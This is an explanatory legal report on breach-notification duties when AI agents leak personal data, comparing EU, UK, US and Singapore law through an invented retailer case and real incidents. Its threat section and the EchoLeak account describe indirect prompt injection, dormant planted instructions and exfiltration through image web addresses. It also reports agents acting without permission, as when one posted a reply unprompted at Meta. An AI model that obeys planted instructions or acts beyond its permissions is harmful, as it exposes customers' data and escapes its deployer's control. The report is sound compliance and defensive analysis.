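# Breach notification and incident duties when an AI agent leaks data

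## How AI agents leak data and what reporting laws ask for

Breach notification is the legal duty to tell a regulator, and often the people concerned, that an organisation has lost or exposed personal data. California enacted the first general statute of this kind in 2002. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has placed the duty on nearly every organisation since 2018. The UK kept those rules when it left the EU, and Australia and Singapore have their own schemes. The drafters had hackers, stolen laptops and misdirected emails in mind, not software that picks an attachment, writes the covering message and sends both before anyone has checked them.

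AI agents now do that kind of work, and some have exposed data. The existing duties mostly fall on organisations, whatever tools they use, so a company cannot answer a regulator by blaming its software. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a report on agents by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states that agents are not legal entities. Organisations therefore stay responsible for how they use personal information, even if they try to blame the agent. The report is not formal guidance, but other regulators are unlikely to disagree on this point.

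### What an agent is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, sending messages or calling other programs, without a person approving each step. This is a working definition, as there is no legal one. The law firm Slaughter and May noted this gap in *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. Regulators have therefore written their own definitions.

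The AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, and the ICO roughly agree on what an AI agent is. The AEPD's guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), describes an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal, splits the task into subtasks and carries them out with different tools. The ICO lists four capabilities: perception, planning, action, and learning or memory. It excludes chatbots with no connection to outside tools, though it has seen people call those agents too. The exclusion makes sense for breach purposes because a chatbot without tools can reveal something in an answer but cannot open the customer database and email it to someone.

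Lawyers and many statutes use the word "agent" for a person or firm with authority to act for another. In this report, we always call that person or firm a "legal agent".

### Why an agent can leak

An AI agent can leak data at several points while handling a task. When a customer emails about a late parcel, for example, the agent's software sends the text to a language model, which returns a plan to find the order, check with the carrier, and write a reply. The software carries out each step with whatever logins the company has given it and sends the results back to the model, continuing until the reply is sent.

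An agent's logins are one source of leak risk. Companies give agents credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder into a system) because, as the AEPD points out, an agent limited to services without a password would automate very little. Some agents control the cursor and view the screen, so they can open everything the human user can. Broad permissions also make a small failure more serious, because anyone who gains control of the agent can use it to move from one system to the next.

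The text an agent reads is another risk. Emails, web pages and PDFs come from strangers, and the model receives them in the same stream as its instructions, so it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in such material and the agent follows it as if its user had given it.

An agent's memory can also leak data over time. A support agent may store past complaints to handle later ones better, and if the company keeps them all in one undivided store, details of one customer's case can turn up in another's. The AEPD distinguishes this working memory from the activity logs, which also hold personal data. When several business processes share one model, its logs collect the prompts from all of them. An investigator's best evidence is the trace, the step-by-step record of what an agent read, decided and did, but the trace can itself leak. Rerunning the job won't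 always reproduce what happened, since small differences in timing or input may change what the agent does.

Finally, an agent can leak data through its outputs, of which the final reply is only the most visible. The AEPD observes that every call to an internet service is in effect an output, one that the user and even the company may never see. A harmless reply is therefore weak evidence that the agent sent no personal data elsewhere while producing it.

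The AEPD borrows a rule of thumb from browser security called the Rule of 2. An agent may do no more than two of these three things: process unvetted material, access sensitive data, and act without supervision. The AEPD's example of a set-up to forbid is an agent that answers incoming email automatically and has unrestricted access to sensitive information. A customer-service agent with full access to the customer database seems to fit that description, unless a person approves what it sends.

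### Three situations

Reporting law treats three situations differently, and people discussing "AI breaches" often run them together.

#### The deployer's own agent makes a mistake

An AI agent can leak data even when nobody attacks the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The AEPD's chapter on threats deals with most such leaks under "authorised processing", meaning work the agent had permission to do. An agent with access to too many company files may pull in records the task doesn't need and pass them to an outside service. A document may go out with hidden metadata still in it, such as author names or an edit history. Errors can also build up over a long task. If a badly framed query returns incomplete data and the agent treats it as complete, every later step is affected. The chapter also lists misalignment under this heading, where an agent pursues goals that differ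 from those of its user or organisation, and says this can include disclosing sensitive information to third parties.

Small examples are easy to find. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) retells the story of an entrepreneur whose agent mixed up the names of two chats and posted a bank statement showing all the spending in the company's general Slack workspace.

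A larger incident, at Meta, is harder to classify. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission. An employee followed the advice, and for more than two hours a large amount of company data was accessible to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that a spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Although a person acted on the agent's advice and the data was exposed only to colleagues, this could still be a breach in law, because access by unauthorised employees can also count as one.

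Singapore's first reported AI-related breach came from faulty AI-written code, not from an agent's decision to send data. Bee Cheng Hiang, a food retailer, exposed more than 95,000 customer email addresses in marketing emails sent to batches of 1,000 customers. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) attributes the breach to a bad AI prompt. *Singapore’s First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails* (Jungco, 2026) adds that the company had deployed AI-generated code without adequate testing. For reporting purposes, this is an ordinary software fault. The duty to report is no smaller, because the customers' addresses were exposed either way.

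#### Somebody manipulates the deployer's own agent

In these cases, an outsider, or sometimes a legitimate user, deliberately manipulates the company's own agent. The AEPD distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the attacker types instructions to the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in something the agent will later read. Indirect injection doesn't require any employee to make a mistake. An agent that summarises incoming mail may act on a planted instruction as soon as it processes the message, before anyone has opened it.

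A compromised agent may gather confidential material and send it out in a web request that looks routine. It may also use its access to several services to spread the attack from email to customer records or project files. Attackers can also plant false material in the agent's memory, or write instructions that stay dormant until a later task triggers them, by which time the source is hard to trace.

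One route on the agency's list, which it calls model leakage, requires no planted instruction. Someone asks a long series of harmless-looking questions and pieces the confidential information together from the answers, none of which would raise suspicion on its own. The AEPD classes this as authorised processing even though it describes an attack, which suggests that the first two situations are less distinct than their headings imply. The chapter lists what could go wrong but does not estimate how often it happens.

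#### Somebody else's agent gets in

The affected organisation, whose systems or data the agent exposed, may not have deployed an agent itself. In a recent Spanish case, an attack through an AI agent altered personal data and reached invoices. In the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, published on 14 September 2026, Francisco Pérez Bes described the notification as the first of its kind the agency had received. He warned that the details came from the affected organisation and still needed analysis.

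#### What changes between them

Under EU and UK law, an accidental leak can still be a personal data breach, which is a breach of security that accidentally or unlawfully leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it (the exact test comes later). How the leak happened affects what the company has to do next. After a mistake, the company may know exactly who received the data and can ask that person to delete it. After a manipulation, it has to assume that the recipient wanted the data, which raises the likely harm, and it also has a cyberattack to report. In the third situation, the affected organisation must usually report an event even though any records of it are on another company's machines.

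The definition also covers incidents in which no data is disclosed. An agent may cause a breach by wiping customer files or by failing because an outside service has gone down.

### The duties one event can trigger

A single incident can set off six kinds of duty. They go to different recipients, and they exist for different reasons:

- A data protection notice lets the regulator check the organisation's response and lets the people affected protect themselves.
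- A cybersecurity report gives national authorities early warning, so that they can help contain an attack and alert its next likely targets.
- An AI incident report tells authorities that an AI system or model has caused harm of a kind the law singles out (the EU AI Act's term is "serious incident"), so that they can see to it that someone corrects the system.
- A notice under a contract tells business customers and partners early enough to meet their own duties.
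- A notice to an insurer lets it check whether the policy covers the event and influence the costs before they grow.
- A market disclosure gives all investors in a listed company the same information when an incident is serious enough to matter to them.

Organisations sometimes avoid reporting a breach to the regulator for fear of starting an investigation. The AEPD's *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2026) says that notifying is part of a controller's accountability and does not necessarily lead to proceedings. Notification is also routine. The agency received more than 2,700 breach notices in 2025, and a monthly report from the AEPD (2026) counts 919 in July 2026 alone. Among so many notices, a single one about an attack by an agent is very little evidence of how often such attacks happen, as Pérez Bes conceded.

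### Who is who

The rest of this report uses two pairs of roles, each from a different body of law. One company can hold a role in each pair.

Data protection law defines the first pair of roles, controller and processor. The controller decides why and how personal data is used and must notify the regulator of breaches. The processor handles the data on the controller's instructions and must report breaches to the controller. Other countries divide these duties similarly under other names; Singapore's statute calls the processor a data intermediary.

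The second pair, deployer and provider, comes from AI law. The deployer puts the agent to work, and the provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product.

To decide whether a supplier is a processor, the AEPD suggests asking who would do the work without the agent. A company that uses an agent to book employees' travel, for example, could have asked an office assistant or hired a travel agency instead. If an outside firm supplies the whole agent as a service, it fills the travel agency's role and is a processor. If the company runs everything on its own machines, there is no outside party to classify. A provider whose model the customer downloads and runs alone is not a processor, because it never handles the customer's data. Classification is harder when a supplier uses the data for its own purposes, such as retraining its model, because it is then no longer simply following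 instructions.

### The retailer example

The following sections apply these questions to an invented case. A retailer has a support agent that answers customers' emails. The agent runs on a vendor's platform, which uses another firm's model. The retailer is the controller and the deployer. The vendor is a provider and, because it handles customer data on the retailer's behalf, a processor. The model firm is also a provider, and if customer data reaches its servers through the platform, it is probably a processor further down the chain.

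At 02:10 Madrid time on a Friday, the agent replies to one customer and attaches a file containing 12,000 customer records and a working key to a database. Of these customers, 7,000 live in Spain, 3,000 in the UK and 2,000 in California. Each record contains a name, an email address and an order history, and the records of 900 Californians also include a driving licence number.

An automated alert fires at 02:14 on Friday, when nobody is on duty, and a person first reads it at 09:30 on Monday, 79 hours and 16 minutes later. The key has worked the whole time. On these facts the leak looks like a mistake by the retailer's own agent, though the trace might still reveal a planted instruction in the customer's message. EU law gives the retailer 72 hours to tell the regulator once it is aware of the breach, so whether it has already missed the deadline depends on when it legally counts as aware.

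## Deciding whether it is a notifiable breach

The retailer has a notification deadline only if the email was legally a breach and was serious enough to report. These are separate decisions, because an embarrassing AI failure may not be a breach, and some breaches only have to be recorded internally.

### The definition in EU and UK law

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The UK GDPR has the same definition. The most detailed guide is *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators agree common positions. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the regulators who receive breach notices wrote them.

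The EDPB reads "breach of security" to include incidents that come from a company's own processing as well as attacks from outside. An agent that emails the customer file to a stranger therefore qualifies, even if every login worked as intended, because the retailer's safeguards should have kept the file inside the company. If the agent instead sends marketing to customers who had opted out, the company has probably broken data protection law without a breach of security.

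The EDPB divides breaches into those of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agent breaches confidentiality when it emails out a file, integrity when it overwrites delivery addresses with wrong ones, and availability when it deletes the only copy of a record. Temporary loss of access is also a breach, unless it comes from planned maintenance. "Loss" includes data that still exists but that the company no longer controls, so the retailer has lost the data even if the customer never opened the attachment. Similarly, the EDPB says a company that loses a USB stick of unencrypted data has to notify, even though it often cannot tell whether anyone has read the stick.

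Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person. Names, email addresses and order histories clearly qualify. The database key is harder to classify, and the next section discusses it.

None of these elements refers to a culprit, and the definition expressly includes accidents. In July 2026, after AI agents had carried out an intrusion with no human attacker directing them, the law firm HSF Kramer concluded that a human perpetrator has never been an element of the EU or UK definition. The text supports that reading. The retailer can therefore conclude that there was a breach without first finding out whether its agent made a mistake or followed a planted instruction. The cause matters later, when the retailer assesses the risk.

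### When a breach is serious enough to report

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. A company that can't say whether its 12,000 customers are at risk must therefore notify the regulator, since it can't show that risk is unlikely, but it may not have to tell the customers. The EDPB says the higher threshold is meant to spare people needless warnings.

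This leaves three outcomes: the company records the breach and tells nobody, it tells the regulator, or it tells both the regulator and the people affected. It must keep a record in every case, and the EDPB recommends that the record include the reasons for any decision not to notify. A company that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Companies face no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, and the EDPB advises them to notify when in doubt.

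Risk here means harm to the people in the records, such as identity theft, fraud, discrimination or a damaged reputation. The company considers how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The EDPB's factors include the sensitivity and volume of the data, how easily a reader could identify someone, whether the people are vulnerable, and who now has the data. A list of customers who get regular deliveries is not very sensitive, but a list of those who have stopped deliveries while on holiday would help a burglar find empty homes. Order histories, which support agents read routinely, can hold this kind of detail.

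Encryption often removes the need to report. If the company encrypted the data well, kept the key safe and has another copy, a stranger who gets the file can't read it and the company hasn't lost the data, so risk is unlikely. This will probably help companies that use agents less often than they expect. An agent usually receives data already decrypted when it logs in to a system, so whatever it attaches to an email is readable.

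Under Article 34, the company need not contact people individually if it had made the data unreadable before the breach, if it acted immediately afterwards so that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise, or if individual contact would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it must make a public announcement or inform people in an equally effective way.

The threshold for notifying the regulator may rise under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Slaughter and May's *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR* says controllers would notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches, which is the current test for telling individuals. Few breaches would then be reported to the regulator alone. The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states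 had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks between the institutions still had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own position.

Australia uses the same threshold for notifying the regulator and the people at risk. An organisation must notify both if a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm to at least one person is likely. It has no duty to notify if it acts promptly and prevents the harm.

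### How US law differs

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's breach rules. Each state has its own statute, and some industries, including healthcare, have federal rules as well. Most of these laws define a breach in terms of unauthorised access to or acquisition of data, and many apply only to listed types of data.

Under section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code, for example, a business must notify residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or when the business reasonably believes so, according to Stanford University IT's *CA 1798.82*. There is no separate test of risk, so the business must notify them even if it thinks harm is unlikely. If it has to notify more than 500 Californians about a single breach, it must also send a sample of the notice to the state's Attorney General, according to the text published by FindLaw.

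The definition of personal information limits what the statute covers. The 2002 act, in a copy hosted by the law firm Steptoe, required a person's name together with a listed item, such as a social security number, a driving licence number or a bank account number with its access code. Later amendments added other items, including medical and biometric data, and a username or email address combined with a password that opens an online account. Because California's statute still covers only what it lists, it doesn't apply to a leak of a person's name, email address and ten years of purchases, although these are personal data in Spain.

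The federal rule for healthcare, made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), is closer to the European approach. It applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers and to the contractors who handle data for them. eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* defines a breach as acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing health information in a way that the privacy rules don't permit and that compromises its security or privacy. A disclosure that the rules don't permit counts as a breach unless the organisation shows otherwise. d3rx's *HIPAA Breach Definition and Four-Factor Risk Assessment (45 CFR 164.402)* lists what the organisation must assess: the kind of data, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

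### Whether an AI agent can be an "employee or agent"

Both US laws exempt certain internal mistakes. Under the text in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), it is not a breach if an "employee or agent" of a business acquires personal information in good faith and for the purposes of the business. In the 2002 act, the same exception applies only if nobody then uses the information or discloses it further without authority. HIPAA has a comparable exception for a "workforce member or person acting under the authority" of the healthcare organisation, provided the access is unintentional, in good faith and within the scope of that person's authority, and leads to no further impermissible use or disclosure.

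The wording of both laws weighs against applying the good-faith exception to an AI agent that opens the wrong customer's file. The agency provisions of California's Civil Code state that any person may be an agent, so "agent" in the breach statute almost certainly means a legal agent. The same code has a separate term, "electronic agent", for a computer program that acts without human review. The legislature adopted that term for electronic contracts in 1999 and did not use it in the breach statute three years later. HIPAA's wording is even less favourable, because its regulations define a person as a human being or an organisation. Good faith is also a state of mind, and neither law provides a way to attribute one to software.

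The opposing argument treats the agent as a tool. When an employee runs a database search, the employee acquires the data, so the employee's good faith counts. On this view, the people who set the agent's task acquire whatever it reads, so their good faith counts. The purpose of the exceptions also supports this view. They save businesses from alarming customers over harmless internal mistakes, and software that opens the wrong file and discards it is probably less of a threat than a curious colleague. The weakness of this argument is that an agent chooses which files to open, so perhaps no employee intended or even knew about a particular search.

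No reported court decision appears to settle the question. A company's better argument is that the software is only its tool. On that view, nobody outside the company acquired anything when the software read a file, so there may be no unauthorised acquisition to excuse. The company can argue this without claiming that its software is an "agent" in the statutory sense.

The dispute also matters less than it first appears, because both exceptions end once the data is disclosed further. The retailer can't use California's exception because the relevant acquisition is by the customer who received the file, who is neither an employee nor an agent of the retailer.

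### Four hard cases

#### The agent reads more than its task needs

Suppose an AI support agent is looking for one late parcel and opens the order history of every customer on the same street. It finds the parcel, answers the question and sends nothing else out. It is unclear whether this was a breach of security and whether the access was unauthorised.

An agent that reads more personal data than its task needs violates the GDPR's rule on data minimisation. There is some support for calling this a breach, because the EDPB's guidelines describe unauthorised or unlawful processing as including any processing that violates the GDPR. But the guidelines also classify a breach as a kind of security incident, and that requirement would add almost nothing to the definition if every excessive search were a breach.

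A more workable test is how the agent reached the data. If the retailer gave it a login to the whole customer database, the agent used access it had been given, and the fault lies in the permission. The retailer should narrow that permission and would be wise to record the event, but it probably has nothing to notify. If the agent got round a restriction, for example by using a password it found in a document, that looks like unauthorised access even if no data left the company. The risk to customers may still be low enough for an internal record to suffice.

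The company also needs to check that the agent sent no data outside the company. Unless the model runs on the company's own machines, everything the agent read may have gone to the model provider.

An agent that reads more data than its task needs is a more serious problem under HIPAA than under the GDPR, because HIPAA's definition of a breach covers "use" and "access" and its privacy rules limit many uses of health information to the minimum necessary. A hospital might therefore have to argue that the workforce exception applies in a situation where a European retailer would have no breach.

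#### The agent shows data to the wrong colleagues

In the Meta incident, which the press reported in March 2026, an employee acting on an agent's advice gave engineers access to company data they had no permission to see. It is unclear whether the data included personal data and whether anyone opened it.

Meta's statement that no user data was mishandled doesn't settle whether there was a notifiable breach. It could mean that the exposed data included nothing about users, or that it did and no one misused it. In the second case there could still be a breach, and data about Meta's own staff would count too. The public accounts don't give enough detail to say more.

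Even if there was a breach, the recipients were colleagues, which usually lowers the risk. The EDPB's guidelines discuss data sent to the wrong department. A company knows its own staff and their procedures and can tell them to delete what they received, so it may be able to treat them as trusted recipients. That can make risk unlikely and so remove the duty to notify, but the breach stays on the company's internal record. However, if an HR agent shows a manager a team member's complaint about that manager, the harm may be worse than if a stranger had received it.

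Elsewhere the law is often more lenient about internal exposure. Singapore's statute treats a breach that stays within one organisation as not notifiable. California's good-faith exception can cover the colleague, because the colleague is an employee, whatever the status of the software. HIPAA's second exception, in the Department of Health and Human Services (2017) edition of the rules, covers an inadvertent disclosure by one authorised person to another at the same organisation. It is written for disclosures made by a person. If an AI agent put the record on a nurse's screen, the hospital may do better to rely on the first exception and argue that the nurse's access was unintentional and in good faith.

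#### The agent passes data to the model provider

Most agents send data to a model provider at every step, so not every such transfer can be a breach. Whether the disclosure was unauthorised depends mainly on the contract. If the provider is a processor and the controller has agreed to the transfer, the disclosure is authorised, even if customers would object to it.

The position changes if an employee connects the agent to a personal account with a provider that has no contract with the company, if the agent calls a service that nobody approved, or if an agent that should handle only order numbers sends whole customer records. In each case the data has gone to someone without authority to receive it. The risk may still be small if the recipient is trusted. The EDPB's example of a trusted recipient includes a supplier that the company often uses, and a provider that deletes the data promptly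 and confirms it in writing could qualify. A provider that has already trained on the data would be much less likely to qualify, since it may be unable to give the data back.

Under HIPAA, a hospital generally needs a business associate agreement with a provider before the provider can handle patient data on its behalf. Without one, the transfer is usually an impermissible disclosure, which the rules presume to be a breach. California's exception might cover the provider more readily than the software, because a provider is a company and can be a legal agent. Whether it is one depends on its authority to act for the business, and a standard subscription may not give it any.

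#### The agent had a weakness that nobody is known to have used

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a worker's email and files to answer questions. The attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved that email along with internal documents. It followed the instructions and wrote confidential text into the web address of an image. The worker's browser fetched the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

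This case clearly involved a security weakness and personal data that Copilot could reach. The flaw could have led to disclosure but had not, so one element of a breach was missing.

The EDPB's guidelines describe a similar case in which a web hosting company finds a coding error that lets any user see any other user's account details. If there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, a notifiable breach may not have occurred. The EDPB adds that the event probably still belongs in the company's records or amounts to a failure to meet the GDPR's security duty.

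A company can reasonably decide that there was no breach if it kept full logs of what its agent retrieved and which addresses it contacted, and finds nothing unusual in them. Without logs, having "no evidence of exploitation" is weak grounds for that decision. In the EchoLeak case, customers were the controllers, but the service ran on Microsoft's servers, so most of them had to rely on Microsoft's word. California law would give the same result for a different reason, because a business has no duty to notify until it knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorised person acquired the data.

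### The Bee Cheng Hiang case

The breach at Bee Cheng Hiang, the Singapore food retailer, shows how a regulator assigns blame when an AI tool is involved. The company had never used an AI tool in its business operations. Chee reports that an employee asked one to write a program that would email a list of customers in batches. The prompt didn't tell the tool to hide the recipients' addresses from each other. Because a couple of brackets were in the wrong position, the resulting code put a whole batch on each email, and every recipient could see up to 999 other addresses.

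The employee tested the program only by checking the activity logs, which showed that the emails had gone out. Opening the test email would have revealed the problem. The program ran on 25 April 2026, and the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), received the company's notification on 27 April. The company stopped the mailing, corrected the code and told all affected customers.

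The PDPC attributed the incident to human error in developing the code, not to a malfunction of the tool. It faulted the company for testing too little, for relying on one employee whose work no supervisor reviewed, and for having no policy on the use of generative AI. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the addresses.

On 2 September the PDPC accepted Bee Cheng Hiang's voluntary undertaking to improve its compliance. The company promised an independent technical review of AI-generated code that involves personal data, test emails to dummy accounts, and an automatic block on bulk messages that show many addresses in one field. It will also write a breach procedure and train its staff. At least two employees now check every bulk email before it goes out. The law allows fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

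The regulator's reasoning wasn't specific to AI. The PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd* describes another email incident, in which a company told employees to check all emails before sending but had no process for checking addresses and did not password-protect sensitive attachments. The commission also said in that case that organisations can't rely only on individual employees' diligence.

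The case is also weak evidence about agents, because a person chose to run the program. If an agent had composed and sent the emails itself, that person would have had no chance to open the test message. The PDPC would probably have asked the same questions about testing and review, but it hasn't yet had to say how much review is enough when software acts on its own.

In Singapore, an organisation must notify the PDPC if a breach is likely to cause significant harm or affects at least 500 people. The leak of 95,000 email addresses easily met the second test, though email addresses alone would probably not meet the first. An organisation does not have to tell the people affected if a breach is notifiable only because of its size, so the company may have done more than the law required when it wrote to all of them.

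The EU sets no minimum number of people affected for a breach to be notifiable. The EDPB's guidelines say that notifying the regulator may be obligatory when a marketing email exposes every recipient's address, if it affects many people or reveals something sensitive. Exposing a psychotherapist's mailing list would therefore be notifiable with far fewer people affected than exposing a food shop's.

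### The retailer's 12,000 records

For the retailer, the first two elements of the European definition are easy to establish. Its safeguards failed, and a customer received a file that no one had authorised the agent to send. The data is personal. Counting the people covered by each law is harder because the laws overlap.

The GDPR applies to a company established in the EU for all the data it handles in the course of that establishment's activities, wherever the people whose data it is live. It also applies to a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people in the EU, but only for those people's data. The UK GDPR works the same way for the UK. The table assumes that the retailer has a single establishment, which handles support for all its customers, and that it does business in California.

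| Where the retailer is established | People covered by the GDPR | People covered by the UK GDPR | People covered by California's breach statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12,000 | 3,000 | 900 |
| UK | 7,000 | 12,000 | 900 |
| California | 7,000 | 3,000 | 900 |

A Spanish retailer would therefore include its Californian customers in the count it gives the Spanish regulator, and would count its British customers under two laws. The other 1,100 Californians, whose records have no licence number, fall outside California's statute in every row and are protected only if the GDPR or the UK GDPR covers them.

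Under Article 33, the retailer should notify the regulator, because it can't show that risk is unlikely when 12,000 readable records have gone to a member of the public. The EDPB's guidelines call for notifying the regulator even in a much smaller case, where a bank sends one customer another customer's monthly statement. It helps that the retailer knows who received the file, but it doesn't know that person's habits and procedures, so it can't treat them as a trusted recipient.

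Whether Article 34 requires the retailer to tell the affected customers is a closer question. A high risk is plausible for the 900 people with licence numbers, because a name, an email address and an identity document number together are useful for fraud. For everyone else, the risk depends largely on what the retailer sells. Orders for pregnancy tests or religious books could reveal a great deal about a person, unlike orders for garden furniture. The customer who received the file may agree to delete it, which would lower the risk. But nobody read the alert for more than three days, so the retailer would struggle to claim that it acted immediately. The working database key could change the assessment for all 12,000 customers in the file, and possibly for others.

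California's law requires less judgement. An unencrypted file with names and licence numbers arrived in a stranger's inbox, so the retailer has good reason to believe that an unauthorised person acquired it. The retailer must notify the 900 people affected and, because there are more than 500 of them, send a sample of the notice to the Attorney General.

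## Exposed passwords, keys and tokens

The retailer's agent emailed out a database key along with the customer file. The retailer needs to assess the key separately because it can see exactly which records were in the file, but knows only which records someone could have accessed with the key. Those might be the same 12,000 records or every order the retailer has ever taken.

### Whether a credential is personal data

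A machine key is a random string that one program uses to log in to another. It normally reveals nothing about any person, so under EU and UK law it is usually not personal data. A customer's password and a token issued to a named employee are different because each is linked to an identifiable person. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), a draft of a common reporting form, lists "user credentials" as a type of breached data, with usernames, passwords and tokens as examples. The EDPB consulted on the draft until 5 August 2026 and planned to settle the timeline afterwards.

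Losing a machine key is a security incident, but the EDPB points out in its guidelines that not every security incident is a personal data breach. The loss becomes one if somebody uses the key to read, change or delete personal data. The duty to notify therefore depends on what the key gave access to and whether anyone used the key.

On a stricter reading, a company that emails a working key to a stranger has arguably disclosed everything the key opens, even if the stranger never looks, because Article 4(2) of the GDPR treats "making available" as a form of disclosure. The EDPB's web hosting example suggests otherwise, since it implies that a flaw may not be a notifiable breach if nobody is known to have exploited it. The example isn't a perfect match, because the hosting company hadn't revealed the flaw to anyone in particular, but it suggests that regulators care more about actual use of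 a key than potential use.

A leaked decryption key can also reopen an old incident. Suppose a company lost an encrypted laptop last year and reasonably decided not to notify anyone. If its agent now leaks the laptop's key, the company must reassess the risk and may have to notify after all, according to the EDPB.

### Logins under US state law

California's list of personal information includes logins to online accounts, so these credentials are protected even if no other personal data leaks with them. A security question and answer count the same as a password. New York, Florida and Illinois also list logins. In California, the duty to notify arises once an unauthorized person acquires the login, even without proof that they used it.

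The statute names only passwords and security answers, so it is unclear whether it covers tokens, which can open an account just as a password does. A business that lost its customers' tokens would be unwise to assume that the statute doesn't apply.

The retailer's database key isn't a customer's login, so California requires no notice for the key alone. But a separate rule in the statute requires notice if a stranger acquires both encrypted data and a key that could make it readable.

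In Europe, a leaked customer login is a personal data breach, but the company still assesses the risk. In one EDPB example, an attacker publishes usernames, passwords and purchase histories from an online marketplace. The marketplace must tell the regulator and, because the risk could be high, its customers, and it should force them to reset their passwords. European regulators found no duty to notify when a cooking website lost the passwords of 1,200 users, because the site had stored the passwords only in a scrambled form that is very hard to reverse and the users went by invented names. The regulators still strongly advised telling users whenever passwords are involved.

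### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held the tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other systems. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, investigators the company hired found that an intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered the cloud systems that ran Drift and took the tokens.

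Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), security researchers at Google, found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The tokens belonged to the agent, but the thief took them from the systems behind it and did not need to trick it into revealing anything.

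Drift's customers had trouble learning what had happened. On 20 August, Salesloft announced a "security issue" and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the alert did not indicate that anyone had already stolen them. On 26 August, Google's researchers relayed Salesloft's view that companies without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later, the researchers reported that the thief had also used Drift's email tokens, and they told every customer, including those without a Salesforce connection, to treat any token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

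According to Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of those customers, the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days working out how the support system was organised. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare rebuilt the sequence from the remaining logs. It heard from Salesforce and Salesloft only on 23 August and notified its own customers on 2 September.

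The support cases contained names and contact details, so personal data had leaked. They also contained credentials, because customers had pasted keys and logs into their requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own tokens and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of them. It couldn't replace other companies' keys, so it urged customers to replace any credentials they had shared in a support case.

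Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thief, who had searched the exported data for cloud keys and passwords, was mainly after credentials. Support agents routinely read this kind of text. A retailer that gives its agent access to old support emails may be giving it passwords that nobody remembers are in them.

### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Keys of that type can safely be public if the database has rules limiting what each visitor may see. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so the researchers could read and change all of it. It held about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in to the site, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, a few of which contained keys to other services. Moltbook fixed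 the problem within hours of Wiz reporting it.

Here too, the credentials belonged to the agents, and the service that stored them leaked them. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote the site's code, so the case is closer to Bee Cheng Hiang's faulty mailing program than to an agent sending out a key.

The email addresses are personal data, but most of the tokens identified software, so their legal status is different. However, a stranger with a token could post as somebody's agent, and a token linked to its owner's email address looks more like that person's credential. Outsiders read the Moltbook data, whereas nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw. Researchers who report a flaw and delete what they saw pose little risk, but the company still has to check whether anyone else accessed the data before they did.

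### How to assess a leaked key

The company should revoke the key before investigating, because every hour the key stays live adds another hour of activity to check. Revoking one key may not be enough. Some systems exchange a long-lived token for a series of short-lived ones, and Salesloft and Salesforce had to cancel both kinds. Salesloft also couldn't revoke the keys that some customers managed themselves, so it told those customers to revoke them in the third-party software. Disabling the account behind a key is safer than deleting it, because investigators will want the account's history.

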